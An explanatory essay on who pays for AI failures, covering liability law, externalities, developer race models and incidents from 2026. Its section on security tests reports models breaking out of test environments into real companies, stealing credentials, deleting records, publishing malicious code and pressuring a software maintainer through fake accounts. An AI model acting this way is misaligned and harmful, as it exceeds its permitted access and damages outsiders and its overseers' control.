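# Who bears the cost of an AI failure, and how that assumption steers safety policy

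## What does it mean to bear the cost of an AI failure?

An AI failure is an event in which an AI system causes harm through a mistake, a breakdown or a design that invites misuse. The harm may be a deleted file, a fake nude photograph, an emptied bank account or, in the cases that worry safety researchers most, a great many deaths. The cost may fall on the developer (the company that trains the model) or on a customer, such as a deployer (a business that uses the model in its own product or work). It may also fall on rival developers and on people who never had anything to do with the system.

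Who bears the cost of an AI failure matters for safety policy because a company has more reason to spend money on preventing an accident if it expects to pay for the damage itself. Economists who model races between AI companies, lawyers who draft liability rules, insurers and the companies' own risk teams all need some assumption about who bears the loss, but they often leave it unstated. An analyst who assumes that the loss falls mainly on the careless developer will tend to recommend leaving developers alone. The case for making developers pay, or for regulating them, is much stronger if the same loss falls on strangers.

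### Where the loss lands

Private loss is harm that falls only on the developer whose system caused it. Suppose a developer lets an AI agent manage one of its own training runs, and the agent corrupts the half-trained model. The company has wasted the computing time and must start again, but nobody outside the company is affected.

Customer loss is harm to the people or firms that bought or deployed the system. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, deleted a law professor's entire syllabus and a year of lecture notes when asked to renumber some pages.

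Shared loss is harm that falls on all competing developers, whichever of them caused it. For example, a model might break out of one careless company's test environment. Even if engineers stop it before it does any damage, an alarmed legislature might halt large training runs for six months at every company, including the careful ones.

External loss is harm to outsiders who neither built nor bought the system. In June 2026 Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, announced a suit against Elon Musk's AI company xAI over fake sexualised images that people had created with its model Grok, according to Claims Journal's *British Lawmaker Sues Musk's xAI Over Sexualized Grok Images* (2026). The people shown in such images may never have used or paid for Grok.

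Real failures usually cause more than one kind of loss. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor. PocketOS was using the agent, which ran on Claude, so its own loss was a customer loss. TechRound reported that, according to the founder, drivers also turned up for their cars and staff could not find the bookings. The rental firms and the drivers had bought neither Claude nor the coding agent, so their losses count as external, even though the firms were paying customers of PocketOS and the drivers were paying customers of the firms. Any business that Anthropic lost because of the incident would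 be a private loss. If the incident had made companies wary of coding agents in general, every developer of such agents would also have suffered a shared loss.

A lawsuit can shift a loss from whoever first suffers it to someone else. Asato is suing to move an external loss onto the developer, and two US state attorneys general are attempting something similar. On November 23, 2026, they sued several of Musk's companies, arguing that the companies avoided safeguards when they designed and launched Grok (AsiaOne, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*, 2026). The suits allege that the companies built a "spicy mode" to produce nudity (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026). xAI, meanwhile, is trying to hold a user responsible. In July it brought its first lawsuit of this kind against a user, accusing a South Carolina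 man of making child sexual abuse images with Grok. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, contrasts that case with the suits that blame the company.

Such disputes are hard to settle because many parties are involved in an AI system before it causes harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists model developers, application builders, deployers and users among those who share responsibility. It adds that victims may struggle to trace a harm to a specific design choice, especially since companies do not publish everything about how they manage risk. Victims usually bear the loss themselves when nobody can trace the harm.

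### Externalities, and a decision about testing

In economics, an externality is a cost that an activity imposes on people who take no part in it. The usual example is a factory that pollutes a river, where neither the factory nor its buyers pay for the fish killed downstream. Internalising such a harm means making the decision-maker count it as its own cost. A government can do this with a tax equal to the damage, or the law can make the factory compensate its victims.

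In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Weil (2024) describes the risks of the most capable AI models as harms that developers create and do not bear. He prefers liability to a tax. He argues that a tax suits carbon dioxide because a ton of it does roughly measurable damage, while nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. He expects the reverse with AI, where the risk of a given decision is hard to price in advance but the harm is easier to trace afterwards. The claim about tracing is the weaker one, given how many parties stand between a model and its victims, and Weil himself grants that tracing will be imperfect.

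Whether a developer gains from skipping safety testing can depend on who pays for the resulting harm. In a hypothetical case, skipping the last two months of testing lets a developer reach the market sooner and earn an extra $400 million, but adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a $20 billion harm. The added risk amounts to an expected loss of $1 billion, which is $600 million more than the developer earns by skipping, but the developer counts only the share of that loss it would bear itself.

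| Who bears the $20 billion harm | What skipping adds to the developer's own expected cost | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, in full | $1 billion | Tests |
| Three developers, a third each | $333 million | Skips |
| The developer, which has only $5 billion to lose | $250 million | Skips |
| Outsiders | Nothing | Skips |
| Customers who see the risk and pay less for an untested product | $1 billion in lost revenue | Tests |
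| Customers who do not see the risk | Nothing | Skips |

The danger is the same in every row. The developer switches to testing once it bears 40 percent of the $1 billion loss, because its share then equals the $400 million it gives up by waiting. When three developers share the harm equally, each counts only its own third and ignores the $667 million that falls on its rivals, so a shared loss is also partly an externality.

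The arithmetic leaves out many factors. Conscience or fear of disgrace could lead a developer to test even when it expects to save money by skipping the tests. Optimism could lead it to skip them. A developer that believes skipping adds only 1 percentage point to the risk sees an expected loss of $200 million, which is less than it would save by skipping, so it skips even if it would have to pay for the whole loss.

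The rows about customers follow *Liability for Accidents*, by the legal economist Shavell (2005). Buyers compare products by their "full price", which is the market price plus the accident losses they expect to suffer. If buyers can see how risky each firm's product is, firms take the right amount of care even without liability, because they can charge more for a safer product. If buyers know only the average risk across the industry, a firm cannot charge extra for making its product safer, and in Shavell's model no firm spends anything on safety. Third parties lack even this imperfect protection. Weil (2025) points out in *The case for AI liability* that an injured user can move to a competitor or demand compensation, but a third party has no purchases to withdraw.

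### Taking more care, or doing less

Testing is a form of care, meaning a precaution a developer takes while doing something it would have done anyway. A developer can also reduce risk by doing less, such as releasing fewer models, connecting fewer of them to people's bank accounts, or withholding a particular model. Economists call how much a developer does its activity level. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) first explained why the difference between care and activity level matters for the choice between the two main rules of accident law.

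Under negligence, someone who causes harm has to pay only if they failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability they have to pay even if they were careful. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* illustrates strict liability with a neighbour whose dynamite sends rubble flying into you, or whose pet tiger bites off your hand. He owes you compensation however careful he was. Courts normally apply negligence and reserve strict liability mainly for unusually dangerous activities like these.

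An injurer spends *x* on care. The probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises, and an accident causes harm *h*. The best level of care for society, *x\**, minimizes the total *x + p(x)h*. Under strict liability, the injurer pays both parts of that total and so chooses *x\**. Under negligence, if a court sets the standard of reasonable care at *x\**, an injurer who spends less still pays both parts, while one who spends *x\** pays only that amount, so the injurer meets the standard. Both rules produce the same care, but a court needs far more knowledge to apply negligence because it has to work out what the right precautions were.

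Strict liability and negligence lead to different activity levels. Each time a careful injurer carries on the activity, society bears *x\* + p(x\*)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm that care does not prevent. The injurer pays all of this under strict liability but only *x\** under negligence, so under negligence it carries on the activity too often.

The testing example shows this with two more invented figures. Suppose a fully tested model still has a 2 percent chance of causing the $20 billion harm, compared with 7 percent for an untested one, and that releasing the tested model earns the developer $300 million. Under negligence, the developer tests the model, owes nothing for the remaining risk and releases it. Under strict liability, it would face $400 million in expected damages (2 percent of $20 billion) to earn $300 million, so it holds the model back. Holding it back is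 the better outcome if the developer's earnings reflect the full benefit of the release. But if users and others gain much more than they pay for, strict liability could stop a release worth making. Weil responds that governments should subsidise the beneficial work directly instead of letting developers pass on their risks.

A court could in principle treat the release itself as careless, but Weil doubts that many would. He notes that when the driver of a large SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a smaller car would have done. He expects courts to ask whether an AI company followed established safety practices, not whether it should have built such a system at all. Weil advocates strict liability, but his forecast fits Shavell's description of negligence as a rule that deals mostly with care alone.

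### When the developer cannot pay

Both rules depend on the injurer having enough money to pay damages. Lawyers call an injurer "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. In the model in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), an injurer with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because it can lose no more than it has. Under strict liability, an injurer with very few assets takes no care at all, and its care increases as its assets grow.

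Shavell found that the problem is milder under negligence, and the testing example shows why. Under strict liability the developer pays for an accident, up to the limit of its assets, whether or not it tested. Testing lowers the chance of having to pay by 5 percentage points, which is worth $400 million only if the developer has at least $8 billion to lose. Under negligence a developer that tests isn't liable, so testing removes a 7 percent chance of losing everything. That is worth $400 million to any company with more than about $5.7 billion. A developer with $7 billion would therefore test under negligence but not under strict liability, and one with $5 billion wouldn't test under either.

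Strict liability also loses much of its effect on whether a developer goes ahead with a risky release when the developer has too few assets to cover the harm. The developer with $5 billion would earn $700 million from an untested release, made up of the $300 million plus the $400 million gained by skipping the tests. It would also face a 7 percent chance of losing its $5 billion, an expected loss of only $350 million, so it goes ahead. The expected harm to everybody else is $1.4 billion, most of which they could not recover. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

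Even a wealthy developer could face this problem, because AI harms could be very large. Weil observes that a catastrophe might bankrupt the liable company or disrupt society so badly that no court could enforce an award. Developers also may not insure themselves against harm they could not pay for, because much of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on victims. In Shavell's example, an injurer with $30,000 who buys full cover for a $100,000 loss spends seven-tenths of the premium this way. Shavell reviews several remedies, including compulsory insurance, minimum assets and direct safety regulation, and each has a flaw. Regulation, for instance, can force a developer to test, but a developer that obeys the rules still does not pay for the remaining harm, so it still has too strong a reason to release its system.

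### Two meanings of "everyone"

People on all sides say that an AI disaster would hurt everyone, but they mean different things by "everyone", and those meanings lead to quite different policies. In economists' models of a race to build AI, the word usually means every competitor, so the competitors share the loss. In public debate it means the public, so most of the loss is external, meaning that it falls on people outside the race.

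If the three developers decide separately whether to skip their tests, each decision to skip earns that developer $400 million and costs each of the three $333 million in expected losses, so each is tempted to skip. If all three do, each gains $400 million but bears about $1 billion in expected losses, which leaves it about $600 million worse off than if all three had tested. They would gain from an agreement to test if each could check on the others. To help, a government might only need to permit and enforce the agreement.

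If the same harm falls on the public instead, and all three companies skip the tests, each gains $400 million and loses nothing. None of them has a financial reason to sign an agreement to test, and allowing them to cooperate would achieve little, since they would jointly prefer to skip. The pressure to test has to come from outside, through liability, a tax or a rule that requires the tests.

A harm that struck everyone would also strike the developers, but a company of 5,000 people is less than a millionth of humanity. If it counts only its own share of a loss that falls evenly on the whole world, it counts almost none of the loss. Extinction is the hardest case, because the people who run the company would die along with everyone else, and no fine could give them a stronger motive for caution. Even so, like Shavell's injurer with $30,000, they can lose only what they have, while the harm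 extends to billions of others.

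## Who has paid for AI failures so far?

No AI failure on record comes close to a disaster of that size. Failures so far have been small enough that, in a few cases, anyone can trace who lost something, who paid for it and who bore the remaining losses. Anthropic appears in most of these cases, partly because it has published long accounts of its own failures. It is paying authors $1.5 billion for books it copied. The companies its models broke into have received a notification and, in at least two cases, help with repairs.

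### Break-ins during security tests

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can break into computers. Typically they set up a fictional company on a sealed network, hide secret information there and tell the model to find it. In 2026 several developers discovered that their models had broken into real companies instead of the fictional ones.

OpenAI disclosed one such case on July 21. Several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In response, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular,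 an outside firm that helps run such tests, had left the connection open.

In the worst of the three incidents, Irregular had given its fictional target a name that also belonged to a real company's website, and Claude attacked the real company in four separate runs. It took login credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The people whose data the company held were therefore victims too.

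In another test, Claude published malicious software in a public library that programmers install code from. It was available for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that install new software to inspect it. One firm leaked its credentials this way, and Claude used them to enter the firm's live database. In the third incident, a research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it determined that the company was real. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, in which an early version of another model broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

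None of these organisations had agreed to take part in a test, so their losses were external, even if some are also Anthropic's customers.

Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on July 27. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic said in its report that it was "working with them to remediate", but did not mention compensation. By September it had notified everyone affected, including in the fourth case. Anthropic also bore some of the burden itself. It halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble, later searched about 481 million transcripts, and gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access for an investigation lasting at least eight weeks. These measures may prevent another break-in, but they do not by themselves restore anyone's deleted records.

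A company that doesn't know about a break-in cannot claim compensation for it. If Anthropic had not gone looking, the victims would probably have borne the whole loss, under either negligence or strict liability. The chance of detection also affects how much care a developer has reason to take. In the testing example, if victims noticed and claimed for less than 40 percent of the harm, the developer would save money by skipping the tests, even if it were strictly liable and had unlimited assets.

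It is also unclear how to divide the blame. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a developer fails to make a model behave as intended. Irregular would share the blame for an operational failure. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly and had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real, which suggests that more of the blame belongs to the company that trained them. Anthropic had already written that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", though that is not an admission of legal liability.

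A court applying a negligence standard could examine the precautions that Anthropic itself said could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, such as checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the tests as they ran. Under strict liability, the victims would not have to prove negligence, but they would still have to show what they had lost.

Developers test a model to protect the public by learning how dangerous it is before release. These cases also show that a badly contained test can endanger outsiders who would otherwise have been safe that day. More testing reduces expected harm only if the tests are secure.

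Other developers had similar trouble. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026). In September, The Indian Express reported three such intrusions by Google's model (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

Governments run these tests as well. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. The institute's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, describes how the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the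 project's maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted. If someone had been harmed, they could have blamed either the institute or Anthropic, and each could have blamed the other.

### The $1.5 billion copyright settlement

Anthropic's largest payment to outsiders came from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which authors sued over pirated copies of their books that the company had collected for training. No AI system malfunctioned, so this was not an AI failure in the usual sense, but the case shows what it takes for people outside an AI company to get paid for harm done in building AI.

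In 2025 Anthropic agreed to settle a copyright lawsuit by paying $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, and destroying the pirated copies. A federal judge in San Francisco approved the deal on July 20, 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). The first payments, of about $2,203 per book, were due in the week of November 23. They make up around 70 percent of each award, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026). Anthropic's initial public offering then started a 30-day deadline for paying the final $450 million.

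*Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not cover the whole bill. Anthropic's shareholders bear what the insurers did not pay. An author receives the same payment either way, but the split affects the company's incentives, because a developer deciding how much care to take will count the uninsured part of a loss and any rise in its future premiums, and may ignore the rest.

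Anthropic had $131 billion on hand by October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so the $1.5 billion settlement now equals a little over 1 percent of that. A trial could have cost far more. US copyright law allows a court to award up to $150,000 per work for wilful copying, and the settlement covers about half a million books at $3,000 each, so the maximum award would have been around $75 billion. Experts cited in the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence IPOs shift the paradigm* suggest that losing in court could have crippled or ended the company.

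That prospect gave both sides a reason to settle, since Anthropic could have gone bankrupt and the authors could have won an award it could not pay. The $3,000 figure therefore probably reflects the risks of a trial and Anthropic's ability to pay, as well as what a copied book was worth to its author. Even a very large payment may not match the harm a developer caused, since nobody established how large the harm was.

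The authors had several advantages that the victims of the break-ins lack. They could list the books and show that one company had held the copies. Copyright law sets a range of damages per work, so they did not need to prove how much money they had lost on each copy. A class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, let them combine half a million claims, most of them too small to justify a separate lawsuit. Someone whose details were in a database that Claude copied would first have to learn of the copying, and then show what they had lost because of it.

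The table compares these cases with the fake sexualised images that people made with Grok.

| Case | Who suffered the harm | Who has paid | Who is left with the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude enters outside systems during Anthropic's tests | The organisations, and people whose data they held | Anthropic, for its own investigation and some help with repairs | The organisations and those people, for anything the repairs do not undo |
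| Claude targets a software project during a UK government test | The project's maintainer, though the institute reported no harm | Nobody | The maintainer, for any time wasted |
| Anthropic copies pirated books | Authors | Anthropic, with insurance not covering the full amount | Anthropic's shareholders, and authors whose loss exceeded their award |
| Users make fake sexualised images with Grok | The people shown | Undecided, with lawsuits under way | The people shown, unless they win |

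Deployers sometimes pay too. A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed. Families have also sued developers over deaths they blame on chatbots.

### Counting the victims

A handful of cases cannot show how often outsiders bear the cost of AI failures. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) describes a larger collection, the Register of AI Risks & Remedies. Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, assembled it in a research collaboration with the charity Oxfam. In October 2026 the register had 103 entries, drawn from investigations, court proceedings, media coverage and technical reports. It ranks risks by severity, identifies who bore the costs, and assesses how ready the remedies are.

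Chakravorti writes that people have borne these harms "mostly without consent or return". His examples include a person in the Netherlands wrongly flagged by a fraud-detection algorithm, a Polish doctor whose skills declined from relying on an algorithm, and a Kenyan content moderator whose traumatic job was labeling toxic content. He argues that Anthropic should publish a separate statement of such risks to the public.

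The Dutch case is clearly an external loss, but the other two are harder to classify. The doctor used the tool, so the lost skill resembles a customer loss, but patients would bear much of the harm if the doctor then missed something when working without it. The moderator was harmed as a worker, doing a job that AI companies need done to build their systems. If we divide losses among developers, customers and outsiders, we can easily miss people who do a small part of the building on terms set by someone else.

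The register's 103 risks are better evidence of the variety of victims than of their number, since one risk may have affected a single person and another many thousands. A high share of entries about uncompensated victims also does not show what share of all AI losses goes uncompensated. Chakravorti set out to document people who had borne AI's costs, and he drew on material that exists because somebody investigated, sued or complained.

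The AI Incident Database indexes individual incidents of harm and near-harm from AI systems, including those caused by system errors and by deliberate misuse (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). Its entries list the parties allegedly harmed and the alleged developer and deployer. MIT researchers have built a tracker from the database that lets users sort incidents by criteria including the number of people affected and the alleged developer.

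The tracker uses a language model to read the reports of each incident and rate the harm in 13 categories, such as physical harm, property damage and financial loss, on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* states that the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. That is reasonable for spotting broad patterns, but many individual ratings could still be wrong. An incident can also appear in several categories, so adding up the categories would count some incidents more than once.

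Even a perfect rating of harm would not show who paid. If a fraudster uses a cloned voice to take $10,000 from a bank customer, the financial harm looks the same in the first news report whether the bank later refunds the money or refuses. Compensation often comes long after the report that puts an incident in a database, as it did for the authors, so somebody would have to update the entry to record it.

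The two collections also cover different kinds of harm. MIT's tracker rates single incidents, so it leaves out harm that builds up over many events, such as people losing work to AI. Chakravorti's register includes gradual harm, such as doctors losing skills. Gradual harm rarely leads to compensation, because it doesn't happen on a particular day and often isn't caused by a particular system.

### Losses that no database would contain

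Reporting to the AI Incident Database is voluntary, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that some sampling bias is inevitable. The break-ins show that many incidents could go unreported. Two of the victims did not know anything had happened, so they could not have reported it. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts, and its staff found the fourth incident only while collecting material for METR. A developer that never searched would have had nothing to disclose, so it would look safer in any count of incidents than one that searched and disclosed what it found.

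It is hard to say whether the public record overstates or understates how often developers pay. Lawsuits are public and attract reporters, which makes developers seem to pay more often than they do, but companies' refunds to customers and private settlements with victims may never become public. Esmer and Ozel (2026), in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, call for a standardised and independently verified system for tracking AI's harms. Such a system would be much more useful for this question if it followed each case until someone had paid or the victim had given up.

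Even with better reporting, the record would still lack catastrophes. In the testing example, a tested model had a 2 percent chance of causing a $20 billion harm and an untested one had a 7 percent chance. If the risks of separate releases are independent, the chance that ten releases in a row cause no such harm is 82 percent with testing and 48 percent without it. A clean record of ten releases is therefore only weak evidence that the developer has been careful, even though the expected harm over ten releases is $4 billion with testing and $14 billion without it.

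The pattern of who has paid so far may not hold in a catastrophe either. Anthropic could easily afford its settlement with the authors, but if one of its models did $1 trillion of damage, paying out all $131 billion the company had on hand would still leave 87 percent of the victims' losses uncompensated.

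## What follows if only the careless developer loses?

Outsiders bore much of the harm in the cases above. One family of race models instead assumes that if a developer skips safety precautions and something goes wrong, that developer loses everything it has gained and nobody else loses anything. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) used this assumption to work out when governments should regulate a race to build AI, and concluded that regulation does harm when the risk is low. The conclusion follows from the model, but a modest loss to outsiders is enough to overturn it.

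### How the race works

Two developers race to complete *W* development steps. The first to finish wins a prize *B*, which they split if they finish together. In each round, each developer plays either safe or unsafe. Playing safe costs *c* and moves the developer forward one step. Playing unsafe costs nothing and moves it forward *s* steps (*s* > 1). With *s* = 1.5, the value in most of the published examples, a race of 100 steps takes a safe developer 100 rounds and an unsafe one about 67. In every round, the two developers also share a smaller income *b* from the products they already sell, in proportion to their speed.

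An unsafe developer risks a setback that wipes out all its earnings. The probability of a setback is *p* for a developer that plays unsafe in every round, and half of *p* for one that does so half the time. Monitors may also catch an unsafe developer in any round, and it then earns nothing for that round.

Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory to model a population of developers who race in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more, rather than working out the best strategy. Some always play safe, some never do, and others start safe and then copy their rival's previous move. Success is average earnings per round, so a prize is worth more if it arrives sooner.

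### The two thresholds

In a short race, the prize is so much larger than the income from each round that *b* and *c* can be ignored. Two safe developers each earn half of *B* over *W* rounds, a rate defined here as 1 unit. Two unsafe developers also split the prize, but they finish *s* times as fast and keep their winnings only with probability 1 − *p*. An unsafe developer that meets a safe one wins the whole prize, and the safe one gets nothing.

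| Average earnings per round | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer plays safe | 1 | 0 |
| Developer plays unsafe | 2*s*(1 − *p*) | *s*(1 − *p*) |

Developers as a group earn more by playing safe if 1 > *s*(1 − *p*), or equivalently if *p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Safe play spreads by itself only if safe developers do better than unsafe ones and so attract more imitators. In a population that is half safe and half unsafe, a developer is equally likely to meet either kind of rival, so adding up each row of the table shows that this requires 1 > 3*s*(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*). Developers that copy their rival's last move do no better than those that always play safe, because in a short race an unsafe rival that gets ahead in the first round stays ahead.

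With *s* = 1.5, the thresholds are 33 percent and 78 percent, and they divide the possible levels of risk into three zones.

Han and colleagues call the range above 78 percent the compliance zone. In that range, developers play safe without being told to, so a rule requiring it changes nothing.

The dilemma zone covers risks between 33 and 78 percent. At a risk of 60 percent, two unsafe developers earn 0.6 each, while two safe ones earn 1 each. Yet each developer does better by playing unsafe, whatever its rival does. It earns 1.2 instead of 1 against a safe rival, and 0.6 instead of nothing against an unsafe one. A rule that made both play safe would leave both better off.

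The innovation zone covers risks below 33 percent. At a risk of 10 percent, two unsafe developers earn 1.35 each, and a rule that forced them to play safe would cut that by about a quarter. Han and colleagues warn that such a rule "would destroy this significant social welfare gained through innovation".

More competitors make the dilemma worse. With five developers, the first threshold stays at 33 percent but the second rises to 94 percent, because a group of five is more likely to include someone who plays unsafe and takes the prize.

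The innovation zone depends on the value of speed as well as on who bears the loss. Two unsafe developers win the same prize as two safe ones, but sooner. If we compare total winnings instead of winnings per round, and still ignore the small round income, safe play is better for the group at any risk above zero. The zone exists because Han and colleagues treat a prize that arrives in two-thirds of the time as worth 50 percent more. That is reasonable if the developers can go straight on to another equally valuable race, but less so if they are racing for a single prize that will still be there a year later.

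### Adding the outsiders

Han and colleagues define social welfare as the average earnings of the developers in the race, which excludes everyone else's gains and losses. They mention that a disaster could affect society as a whole, but their supplementary analysis extends the loss only to rival developers. In a follow-up, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) defend the focus on private loss by describing AI risk as "more directed towards individual developers or users than collective ones", but they also leave users' losses out of the payoffs. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review, criticizes existing race models for neglecting users' behaviour and pressure from society.

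Han and colleagues do not calculate what happens when outsiders lose as well, but their model makes it easy to do. Suppose that whenever a setback costs an unsafe developer some amount, outsiders lose *h* times that amount. Two unsafe developers still earn *s*(1 − *p*) each, but each also imposes an expected loss of *hsp* on outsiders. Safe play is now better for developers and outsiders taken together if

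1 > *s*(1 − *p*) − *hsp*, or *p* > (1 − 1/*s*)/(1 + *h*).

If outsiders lose nine times as much as the developer, the first threshold falls from 33 percent to 3.3 percent. The second stays at 78 percent, because the developers' own earnings have not changed. The table shows the effect at four levels of risk, still with *s* = 1.5. Amounts are in units of what a developer earns per round when everyone plays safe.

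| Risk of a setback | Each unsafe developer earns | Outsiders lose, per developer | Net result (safe play gives 1) | What developers do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.47 | 0.27 | 1.20 | Play unsafe |
| 10% | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0 | Play unsafe |
| 60% | 0.60 | 8.10 | −7.50 | Play unsafe |
| 90% | 0.15 | 12.15 | −12.00 | Play safe |

At a risk of 10 percent, governments should leave developers alone under the original model. Once outsiders are included, their losses cancel the developers' entire earnings, and a rule requiring safe play would be worth one unit per developer. Leaving developers alone is still right only when the risk is below 3.3 percent.

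The right value of *h* depends on the kind of failure. It is zero when an AI agent corrupts its owner's half-trained model, so the original thresholds apply. For a model that helped someone start a pandemic, *h* could be enormous. At *h* = 99, the first threshold has already fallen to a third of 1 percent.

A defender of the original model could fairly object that outsiders also gain from faster progress, for example through better medicines, which pushes the threshold back up. If a successful race brings outsiders nine times what the developers earn, and a setback destroys that benefit as well as causing the ninefold loss, the first threshold is 17.5 percent, still only about half the original figure. It would return to 33 percent only if outsiders lost nothing beyond the benefits they had hoped for.

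Liability would do little to close the gap in this model. An unsafe developer already loses everything it has earned in a setback, so it has nothing left to pay damages with unless it has other assets.

### Why sharing the loss among rivals seems to change nothing

Han and colleagues report that their thresholds for a short race stay the same when rivals share the loss. The algebra is correct, but rivals share very little in their version. When an unsafe developer suffers a setback, its safe rival loses a fraction of its own earnings. That rival has already lost the race, so it can lose only its income from each round, which is tiny compared with the prize. When both developers play unsafe, neither suffers from the other's setback, so their payoffs are the same as they were without sharing.

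Suppose instead that a setback at either developer wipes out the winnings of both. If the two risks are independent, a pair of unsafe developers keeps its winnings only with probability (1 − *p*)², and the thresholds fall to about 18 percent and 71 percent. So sharing the loss can matter a good deal even in a short race.

Adding outsiders, by contrast, lowers only the first threshold, because developers feel part of a shared loss but none of an external one.

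### When the prize is a long way off

In a long race, the prize is too distant to matter, so developers care mainly about the income from each round. Han and colleagues set that income at 4 and the cost of safety at 1. Two safe developers earn 1 each per round, while two unsafe ones earn 2(1 − *p*), which is more when the risk *p* is below 50 percent. But if nobody monitors the race, developers that copy their rival's last move start to displace unsafe ones at a risk of only 25 percent. Between 25 and 50 percent, developers are more cautious than their own average earnings justify, so Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking.

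The 25 percent figure arises because the payoff table oddly assigns no risk of a setback to a developer that copies an unsafe rival, even though that developer plays unsafe in every round except the first. If it ran the same risk as its rival, both thresholds would be 50 percent and there would be no excess caution to correct.

Counting outsiders' losses reverses the advice. If outsiders lose nine times what the developer loses, safe play becomes better for society at a risk of 5 percent instead of 50. Developers would then be too reckless at risks between 5 and 25 percent, and above 25 percent their caution would be good for society.

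Sharing the loss among rivals perversely discourages caution here, because a setback at an unsafe developer also wipes out a careful rival's income. Being careful then looks less profitable, so fewer developers imitate it. Full sharing raises the 25 percent threshold to 50 percent. Han and colleagues count this as an improvement because it removes caution they consider excessive, but for outsiders it would mean more developers taking risks.

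### Penalties, rewards and networks

The same researchers then studied how to move developers out of the dilemma zone. In the 2020 model, a safe developer can slow down an unsafe rival as punishment, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to share knowledge, but doing so also slows the safe developer. Han and colleagues find that punishment generally reduces unsafe play in the dilemma zone, and that it can work even when it slows the punisher as much as the target. If safe developers are willing to halt the whole race this way, they can remove the dilemma entirely.

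Strong punishment that sets the punisher back only a little also suppresses unsafe play in the innovation zone, which Han and colleagues describe as over-regulation. Rewards, in which one safe developer helps another go faster, never discourage unsafe play where the risk is low. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and punishment when the risk is clearly high.

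That advice is sensible if the main danger of a mistake is excessive caution. But if a failure could harm outsiders, it may be worse to do too little about a 10 percent risk that everyone thought was harmless. The preference for rewards is then much harder to defend.

A third option is to let developers choose their own obligations. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), developers may sign a binding agreement to act safely, and only those that sign and then break it face a penalty. This avoids punishing risks that benefit the developers. It also gives developers in the innovation zone no reason to sign, since they earn more when they all play unsafe, and it gives outsiders who would be hurt no say.

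Outside enforcers also need the right incentives. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which AI companies buy services from private regulators to show that they meet government targets. It warns against paying these regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour, because companies would learn to adjust their conduct to how hard the regulators were looking, and the regulators would have little reason to develop better methods.

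Real developers also differ in how many rivals they face. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places the players in networks where a few have many connections and most have few. In a short race, unsafe play becomes less common in the dilemma zone but does not disappear. Making the best-connected developers permanently safe leads many others to play safe too. A regulator with limited staff might take this as a reason to start with the largest companies.

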